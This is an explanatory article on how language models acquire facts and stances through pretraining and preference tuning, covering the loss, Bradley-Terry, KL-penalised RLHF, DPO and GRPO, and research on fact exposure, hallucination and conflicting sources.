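# How language models learn facts and values from data, and how preference tuning shapes their answers on contested questions

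## What do pretraining and preference tuning do, and what counts as a contested question?

A large language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, it picks one token, adds it to the passage and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. People ask them about settled facts, such as who was president in 2006, and about contested issues, such as immigration or abortion.

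Developers build a language model assistant in two main phases. In the first and longest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, first with example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then with judgements about which of several answers is better (preference tuning). The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the basic form of these stages, the model learns facts and opinions from the same texts and the same judgements.

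### Predicting text

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from the web, books, code and documents. Labs gather 10 to 20 times as much text as they use, so they select heavily before training starts.

The measure of success is the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, given all the tokens before it. Over a whole text:

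loss = − Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after reading the words before it, its loss on that word is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss.

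The pretraining objective rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six in ten passages with this opening continue with "Canberra" and four in ten with "Sydney", a common mistake about Australia's capital. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has almost no loss on the six passages but a loss of 4.61 on each of the other four, for an average of 1.85. A model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 averages 0.67, the lowest possible loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers.

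Real training is less crude than this, because a model sees far more than five words of context. If the mistake is common on travel forums and rare in encyclopaedias, a model achieves the lowest loss by distinguishing the two settings. A base model can therefore learn both the fact and the error. The same is true of opinions. The training text includes a party's website and its opponents' websites, and a model achieves the lowest loss if it can continue either one.

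A base model continues documents, and an answer to a question is only one possible continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this by giving two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models have learned the fact and name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the name in a sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

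### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict the tokens of each answer given its prompt. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, released two years later, used about a million, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o.

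The loss still has no term for truth. If the example answers take a side, or avoid taking one, the tuned model tends to do the same. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect through training.

### Turning judgements into a score

Imitation requires someone to write a good answer. Preference tuning relies on the easier task of judging which of two answers is better. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two answers and marks a preference, often on a scale of five or eight steps that the developers then reduce to a win or loss. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs roughly a dollar or more and a frontier model's judgement costs under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier but less biased than model judgements. Bias is the bigger worry on contested questions, because noise averages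 out over many pairs while bias pushes them all the same way.

To get from wins and losses to a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

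The reward model that produces these scores is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Because developers start from a pretrained model, some of its leanings can carry over into the scores, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

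A preference label records which of two answers an annotator chose, but not why. The chosen answer may be more accurate, clearer, or just closer to the annotator's politics, and all these reasons end up combined in one number. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, because it only had to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

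Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for tokens in answers that scored worse. PPO limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. It also trains a network, called a value function, to estimate future reward. "Value" here means a numerical forecast, not a moral or political value, though Lambert notes that RLHF papers do not always distinguish the two senses.

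The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it is most reliable on answers like those in its training pairs. Hard enough optimisation will turn up strange answers that score well and please nobody. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the SFT model:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

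Here x is a prompt and y is an answer that the tuned model writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(tuned probability / starting probability) over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The developers choose beta (β), a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model and reduces the influence of the reward.

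This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

tuned P(y | x) = starting P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The tuned model's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of that product over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula above can be derived from the objective, which is the average of r − β log(tuned / starting) with the penalty written out. Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the objective equals −β times the average of log(tuned / (starting × exp(r/β))). Normalizing by Z(x) turns this into −β × KL(tuned model ‖ the formula above), plus β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the tuned model matches the formula exactly.

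To see what β does, suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores B one point higher.

| β | Probability of B after tuning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

Under the formula, if the reward model gives two answers the same score, their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the starting model. A leaning on contested questions (a consistent tilt towards one side across many of them) would therefore survive tuning unchanged if it made no difference to the scores. In practice, training only approximates the formula, because it uses a limited sample of prompts and answers and stops short of the optimum. Christian and colleagues write exp(β × reward), so their β is the inverse of the one used here.

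### DPO, GRPO and newer recipes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form solution around, so that the reward becomes a function of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log(tuned P(y | x) / starting P(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, because it runs over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the preference pairs:

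loss = −log σ(β log(tuned P(chosen) / starting P(chosen)) − β log(tuned P(rejected) / starting P(rejected)))

DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, and the model generates no new answers during training. Each step widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This does not necessarily make the chosen answer more likely. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, which leaves more probability for answers that no annotator compared. DPO takes much less compute than PPO but performs slightly worse in comparisons of the two.

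In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. GRPO uses this comparison in place of PPO's value function.

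Since 2024 many developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, the result of a calculation or whether code passes its tests. Some recipes of 2026 then train separate specialist models and use them all to teach a single final model. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, but no program can mark an answer to whether a country should admit more immigrants. For such questions, developers still depend on preference judgements, or on written principles and rubrics that another model applies. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this idea, a model compares answers using principles such as "Is the answer truthful?", an example Lambert gives.

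Researchers disagree about how much tuning changes a model. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argued that models get their knowledge "almost entirely during pretraining" and that tuning mainly teaches a format. Lambert agrees that the base model sets most of the potential and that lighter post-training draws it out, but thinks the *LIMA* account fails for recent models. Base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning start to write out long chains of reasoning, and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. The dispute matters less for stances, because a base model can already write on both sides of most arguments, so tuning could change which side it takes without teaching it anything new.

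### Factual, value-laden and mixed questions

"What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual question because its answer is a claim about the world that evidence can show to be right or wrong. "Should immigration be stopped?" is value-laden and asks for a judgement about what ought to be done. Statistics can inform that judgement, but they don't settle it.

Bhatia and colleagues use almost the same pair of examples, and their data shows that researchers need to separate factual questions from value questions deliberately. They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts on value-related topics from annotators in 75 countries, and found that many of the prompts were purely factual. After filtering these out, they sampled 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven topics.

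"Does immigration harm the country?" is a mixed question, about both facts and values. Evidence can show what happens to wages, rents, tax revenue and crime when more people arrive. But the answer also depends on what counts as harm: whether cheaper goods make up for lower pay in some trades, whether the immigrants' own gains count, and whether a change in the language of the high street is a harm at all. Two economists could agree on every figure and still give opposite answers. Mixed questions also make the training signal ambiguous, because an annotator who rejects an answer may object to a number in it or to its idea of harm, and the label is the same either way.

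A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, over the facts, the values or both. This distinction is separate from the three kinds of question. For example, economists dispute the factual question of how far immigration lowers wages, but hardly anyone disagrees about whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, even though that question is value-laden.

People often ask language models questions that call for some judgement. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They used a language model to separate responses that rested mainly on facts from those that needed significant interpretation, and 44% were in the second group. Human reviewers judged the sorting correct in 94% of a sample. The 44% figure does not measure how often people raise contested questions, because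 it also includes things like relationship advice and science-fiction stories.

### Values as expressed stances

Researchers have no agreed way to read a model's values off its parameters, so they usually study the positions that its answers take. Bhatia and colleagues give a precise version. A stance is the position of one answer on a topic, coded as support, neutral or oppose. A model's value on the topic is the average of those codings:

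value on topic T = average of [P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)] over questions on T and the model's answers to them

The researchers sample five answers to each question and have GPT-4o estimate the three probabilities for every answer. They average these over the answers to each question, then over the questions, which gives a triple such as 0.2, 0.7, 0.1. GPT-4o codes each answer by its stance on the topic rather than by the wording of the question, so a "yes" to "Should we stop immigration?" counts as opposition to immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

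Averages can hide differences in how models answer. An even split between support and oppose could come from a model that answers at random, or from one that consistently supports skilled migration and consistently opposes open borders. A "neutral" answer can be a refusal or a careful survey of both sides. On a question that mixes facts and values, a model may be scored as opposed only because it has a wage figure wrong.

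Huang and colleagues define a value more broadly, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. Their definition includes "clarity" and "accuracy" as well as "child safety". They found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses, and the most common was "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations. Findings about a model's "values" may therefore be about its politics in one study and its working habits in another.

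Both groups appeal to revealed preference, the economists' idea that choices show what people want. Observing a model's answers is enough for many purposes, because a slanted answer has the same effect on its reader whatever produced it. But the answers can't establish whether the model holds values. A steady stance might reflect something like a commitment, or it might come from imitating the example answers or from a reward model that scores an agreeable tone highly, and the averages would look the same. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that they judge from observable patterns in responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. Bhatia and colleagues describe latent positions beneath the answers, but they too measure only the answers.

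## How does a language model learn facts from text?

A pretrained model stores facts in its parameters, not in a table that it can look things up in. When a training passage contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra," training adjusts the parameters to make "Canberra" slightly more probable after "The capital of Australia is" and similar wording. One passage changes very little, and updates from millions of unrelated passages follow it. The model can recall the fact once enough of these small changes have built up to make "Canberra" the most probable answer, even when the wording of the question never appeared in training.

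### Three phases of learning

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied this process by training small models on biographies of invented people. Ordinary web text is less suitable because nobody knows how often it states a given fact. Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. A biography gives each attribute in one sentence built from a template. No attribute follows from another, so a model that predicts "Shanghai" after "James Frida Zhu is a native of" must have stored that fact. The researchers tested each person's facts with templates they had not used in that person's training biographies, so memorizing sentences would not help.

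They compared the models' loss on these attributes with that of an ideal model whose predictions use only how common each value is, with no information about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/200, for a loss of 5.3.

The models first learned general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Their loss then plateaued at the best level achievable from those statistics alone, and they began to connect particular details with particular names only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Since doubling the population halves how often each person appears, the models needed a roughly constant number of encounters per person before recall began.

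During the plateau, the loss did not improve, but the models were developing the mechanism they use to recall facts. In models of this type, attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, first gather the parts of a name at its last word. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then work like a lookup table from names to stored information. A later attention layer picks out the attribute the sentence needs. Until that last step works, the correction for a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words and barely affects what the model stores about the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and found that the new model had no plateau.

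Models also left the plateau sooner when some people appeared much more often than others, probably because the mechanisms they developed for the frequent people also worked for the rest. But the rest then appeared less often, so the models learned facts about them more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population gave better results than using either an even or an uneven mix throughout.

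The same experiments suggest where some hallucinations (confident false statements) come from. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who never appeared in training, where a well-calibrated model would have relied on the general statistics. They were less confident in these answers than in those about people they had seen. The errors arose in pretraining, before any tuning or any test that rewards guessing.

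### Why the wording has to vary

Repeating a single sentence is an inefficient way to teach a language model a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence, in two formats, with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence did worse on questions that required them to apply the fact, combine it with another or reason about a counterfactual. Restatements helped even when the training text contained no worked examples of using the fact in these ways.

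In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested how variety in the surrounding text affects learning, using tiny models and 100 artificial facts. Each fact was a pair of tokens, inserted into some of ten types of background sequence. The more types of background a fact appeared in, the longer the models generally took to learn it. But in some setups with very little variety, the models never learned to recall a fact against a new background, however long they trained. If a fact always appears against the same background, the training text doesn't show whether the answer depends on the other token or on the background.

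### How many exposures does a fact need?

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts into ordinary pretraining text at rates they controlled. One was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. A language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents for each fact, in styles such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The researchers then tested 360-million-parameter models on four-choice questions that appeared nowhere in the training text.

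For English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%, climbing steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelling off near 1,000. The curve was roughly logarithmic until it flattened, so each doubling of exposures, such as from 50 to 100 or from 100 to 200, added about the same amount. The exact figures depend on the facts and the questions. Accuracy on a second set of facts, about invented people with common names, started at 60% and levelled off at around 87%, possibly because real people share those names.

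In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that fewer exposures were enough. They added biographies of 20,000 invented people to web text, with each person appearing 1 to 256 times. Their models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100. But their prompts reused a sentence template from training, while Gaber and colleagues asked new questions.

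Lu and Zhang also showed that a model can learn rare facts more slowly with little change in its loss. They trained the same model with standard 16-bit arithmetic and with 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute. The loss on web text differed by only about 2%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. The loss is an average over tokens, and rare facts contribute few of them. For example, if equal-sized groups of people are mentioned 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times each, the most frequent group accounts for about half of all mentions.

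### Why estimates from real corpora differ

For existing models, researchers have to estimate from the training text how often the model saw a fact. They usually count the documents that contain both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, did this for OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, using 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The probability of correct recall rose with the logarithm of this count (a correlation of 0.93). English recall reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion.

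The researchers also looked for the document count that best separates the facts the model recalled from those it did not. In English it was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. That is weak evidence for a threshold, because predicting that the model would recall every English fact would have been right about 80% of the time. The best cut-offs in other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic.

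Gaber and colleagues compare their curve with a 2023 analysis of natural text, in which Kandpal and colleagues found much slower learning. Gaber's team suggests that the older method overcounts exposures to a fact, because a document can mention an entity without stating the fact. For example, a hotel listing may contain both "France" and "Paris" without saying that Paris is the capital. If, hypothetically, only one in ten counted documents stated the fact, 1,000 of them would provide only 100 real exposures.

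Counts can also be too low, because a search for a name misses indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones. A search that adds nicknames and ignores capital letters finds more passages than a search for the name alone, but as few as 27% of them were about the right entity, compared with more than 97% of those found using the labels.

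Even so, when Gottesman and colleagues trained models on this text, the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted recall better than the popularity of either one. Co-occurrence is therefore useful for ranking facts by how likely a model is to recall them, but it is a poor measure of how many times a model must see a fact to learn it.

### Forgetting, and other limits of frequency

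Models both learn and forget facts during pretraining. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, it learned 8% of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. The model learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones, partly, no doubt, because it can only forget what it has learned.

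How a fact is worded may matter too. Among frequent facts, the ones the model got right had appeared somewhat more often with both names spelled out, rather than with "he" or "the 47th president" in place of a name. This is only a correlation, since nobody has yet rewritten the mentions to test whether recall changes.

The language in which a fact appears matters much more. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language was worth only 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the test. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. They also trained models on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, and found no measurable transfer between them. Liu and colleagues, however, found that OLMo could recall some facts in languages where they were rare, mostly because they were common in English. This happened chiefly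 for relations involving names. Shared spelling may explain the difference, since "Paris" is the same string in English and French, whereas the invented names in Gaber's study shared no tokens between English and Arabic.

### Rare facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and the obvious explanation is that they never learned those facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that large models have usually stored them but often can't retrieve them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined two levels of learning:

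- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end. One success on these two tasks is enough.
- A model *knows* a fact if it can answer all four questions about it without that text. Two of them run in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig there?).

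Success on a task means being right in more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they could not directly recall 26–34% of them, and 11–12% remained out of reach even when the models wrote out reasoning first. Popularity made much more difference to recall than to encoding, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

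| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Directly recalled, out of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning first | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and knowing, since one success in two is an easier standard than four in four. But both columns use the same standards, so this doesn't explain why models do so much worse on rare facts. The findings may not extend to facts more obscure than anything on Wikipedia. Small models do fail to store many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

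Language models recognize facts more easily than they recall them. Reversed questions were harder for nearly every model when it had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. Gaber and colleagues also tested recognition, using four-choice questions, so their models might need more exposures to produce the same facts unaided.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) used internal representations to argue that models encode facts they fail to state. Calderon and colleagues think the right prompt would draw out some of this hidden knowledge. When the models reasoned first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. None of these questions requires several steps of inference, so the reasoning probably helps the model retrieve the fact rather than work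 it out.

### What later training can add

One way to update a model is continued pretraining, or further next-token training on new documents. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tried it on three post-trained models, using up-to-date Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. They tested the models after each pass through the text. The loss fell steadily, but the models kept gaining facts and losing them again. OLMo-7B's recall peaked at 49% after the second pass and then declined. The models learned little about rarely mentioned subjects. In a longer run of 100 passes on the main pages alone, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

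Supplying the right document with the question worked better than training. With the document, Llama 8B reached the researchers' 60% mark on 73 of the 100 subjects, compared with 43 after its best round of training. All the training runs updated only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money, so full retraining might do better.

Supervised fine-tuning can also add facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models learning new facts this way began to get some questions wrong that they had previously got right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect. The researchers trained a small model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it could answer before training.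 Accuracy on the test questions rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%.

Fine-tuning might cause this by teaching a model to answer whether or not it knows, or by filling up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for a third explanation, interference between similar names. After learning that the invented place Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts were about random strings of characters instead, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million such facts.

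This fits the results of Zucchet and colleagues, whose models quickly lost facts about people they had already learned about when trained on new people. They traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, where the facts are stored. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, their model learned the question format and kept its old facts, but learned just 1% of the new ones. Penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself worked better. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

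Fine-tuning teaches a model facts faster when the model can already produce them some of the time. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifier codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Correct answers rose from 2.8% to 71.9% over 20 passes through the training data. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. The model learned the code in an average of 2.9 passes if at least one of those answers was right, and 11.4 if none was.

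In a parallel test with gene terms, training on some codes rarely helped with others. Only 5.8% of the codes left out of training changed from wrong to right at any point, and codes that the model had sometimes produced before training were more likely to change this way. Some knowledge that looks new after fine-tuning was therefore already stored during pretraining.

### What "learning a fact" means here

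In all of these studies, a model counts as having learned a fact when it can produce or recognize the right answer to a certain kind of prompt. The same model can pass one test of a fact and fail another. It may complete a sentence from a familiar passage but fail to answer a direct question about the same fact, or it may answer correctly in English but not in Arabic.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so the models learned about Arqous, a made-up spice, the same way they learn about real ones. Learning a fact in this sense doesn't mean the model has checked the claim or believes it.

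Information in the prompt can also override what a model has learned. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it to complete "The capital of France is". The model repeated the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in its training text.

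## What does a model learn when its training texts contradict each other?

A model's training data can include a public health agency's statement that COVID vaccines are safe and a conspiracy site's claim that contaminants in them cause cancer. Pretraining doesn't label either claim as right or wrong, so, as with Canberra and Sydney, one might expect a model to repeat an error about as often as its sources do.

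Models often do better than this and favour the correct version. Researchers have proposed three explanations: accurate text tends to have recognizable surface features, accurate writers resemble one another, and errors vary while true statements fit a single pattern. Each explanation relies on something that usually accompanies truth, so each also suggests when a model will get things wrong.

### Formal style and good spelling

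Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people for *Formality is Favored*. One version might be in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, and the two gave different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. Each version appeared in five wordings, so neither was more frequent. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both versions and checked which version's details the model assigned a higher probability in short test sentences.

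The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of tests, and over a social media version in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The model still favoured newspapers over novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching their style.

None of these people exist, so neither version was true. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features mark text that agrees with most other text. To test this, they put made-up newspaper names in front of some biographies. For some of the people, extra biographies in a neutral style mostly supported the version from one group of newspapers. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people too, although no other training text supported those claims.

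The same method removed the preference for newspaper style when the neutral biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels nine to one. This suggests that models favor formal text only because it usually agrees with the majority, though the experiments used fine-tuning and nobody has repeated them over a full pretraining run.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found a related effect using random strings as source labels. Statements with one label always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other label never did. In a second round of training, the model learned more from new statements that carried the reliable label. The effect was small, and on one test the model learned even more from statements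 with a new label, a result the researchers could not explain.

The source of a claim also affects a model's answer when the conflict is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

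### Groups of accurate and inaccurate writers

A model can also reduce its loss by inferring what kind of writer produced a passage. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognize groups of similar writers, called personas, and that one group consists of writers who are usually accurate. If a passage resembles that group's writing, the model continues it with accurate claims, even on a new topic.

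TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has about 800 questions to which many people give the same wrong answer, such as whether blood type affects personality. Larger models at the time were generally less truthful on it, as one would expect if they were better at imitating what people write. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size.

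Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The test questions were about unrelated facts, so the model couldn't answer them by repeating facts it had just learned. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this tuning and 74% after it. The researchers' own ratings were lower but also rose, from 32% to 58%. Tuning on false answers cut the automatic score to 10%. Tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

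Part of the gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, because many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions from another test, all about misconceptions, tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations, each labeled with the name of an invented writer, to examine the role of the training data. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, two writers were accurate on nearly everything and a third was wrong on nearly everything. In the other, each writer was accurate on only two of the four operators, with little overlap between writers. The researchers also gave the models equations in which new writers used three of the operators,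 then had the models predict how those writers would use the fourth.

When the data included a group of generally accurate writers, the model predicted accurate answers from a new writer who had been accurate so far. Without such a group, it predicted false answers from the same writer, because the most similar writer in the data was wrong about the fourth operator. Both versions of the data included the true meaning of every operator, but the true answers came from a recognizable group only in the first.

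The models also seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. The researchers could read the true answer from the models' internal activity at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of writer the equation named. If large models work the same way, a little tuning could change which answer they give without teaching them anything new. But real writers are harder to sort, because texts aren't labeled with their author's group and accurate writers don't agree on everything.

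### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Another explanation is that models favour whatever compresses their training text best. A model that predicts text well could also be used to store it in less space. The rules of arithmetic cover every correct answer, but random mistakes follow no rule, so a model has to memorize them one at a time. A consistent false rule would be about as easy to store as the true one. If this explanation is right, models should filter out random errors but not consistent ones.

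Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In the random condition, the incorrect solution contained an arbitrary error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a given type contained the same error, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

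The usual way to score such a model is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and see which is more probable. This overstates the model's preference when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose half of the training text gives the right answer and the other half is spread evenly over ten wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer wins every pairwise comparison by ten to one, although the model gives right and wrong answers the same total probability. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

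correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers)

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that copied the training frequencies would also get exactly 50% in the main experiments, so a higher figure indicates a preference for correct answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise wins for the correct answer | Random errors: correct share | One consistent false rule: correct share |
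|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer against random errors. It did prefer the correct answer, but by only 9 points over the 50% baseline, compared with 37 points in the pairwise test. A second set of problems gave 59.4% at the same size. The smaller models' low figures don't show that they preferred errors, because small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in training. The smallest one reached only 64.1% on a similar measure even when its training text contained no errors.

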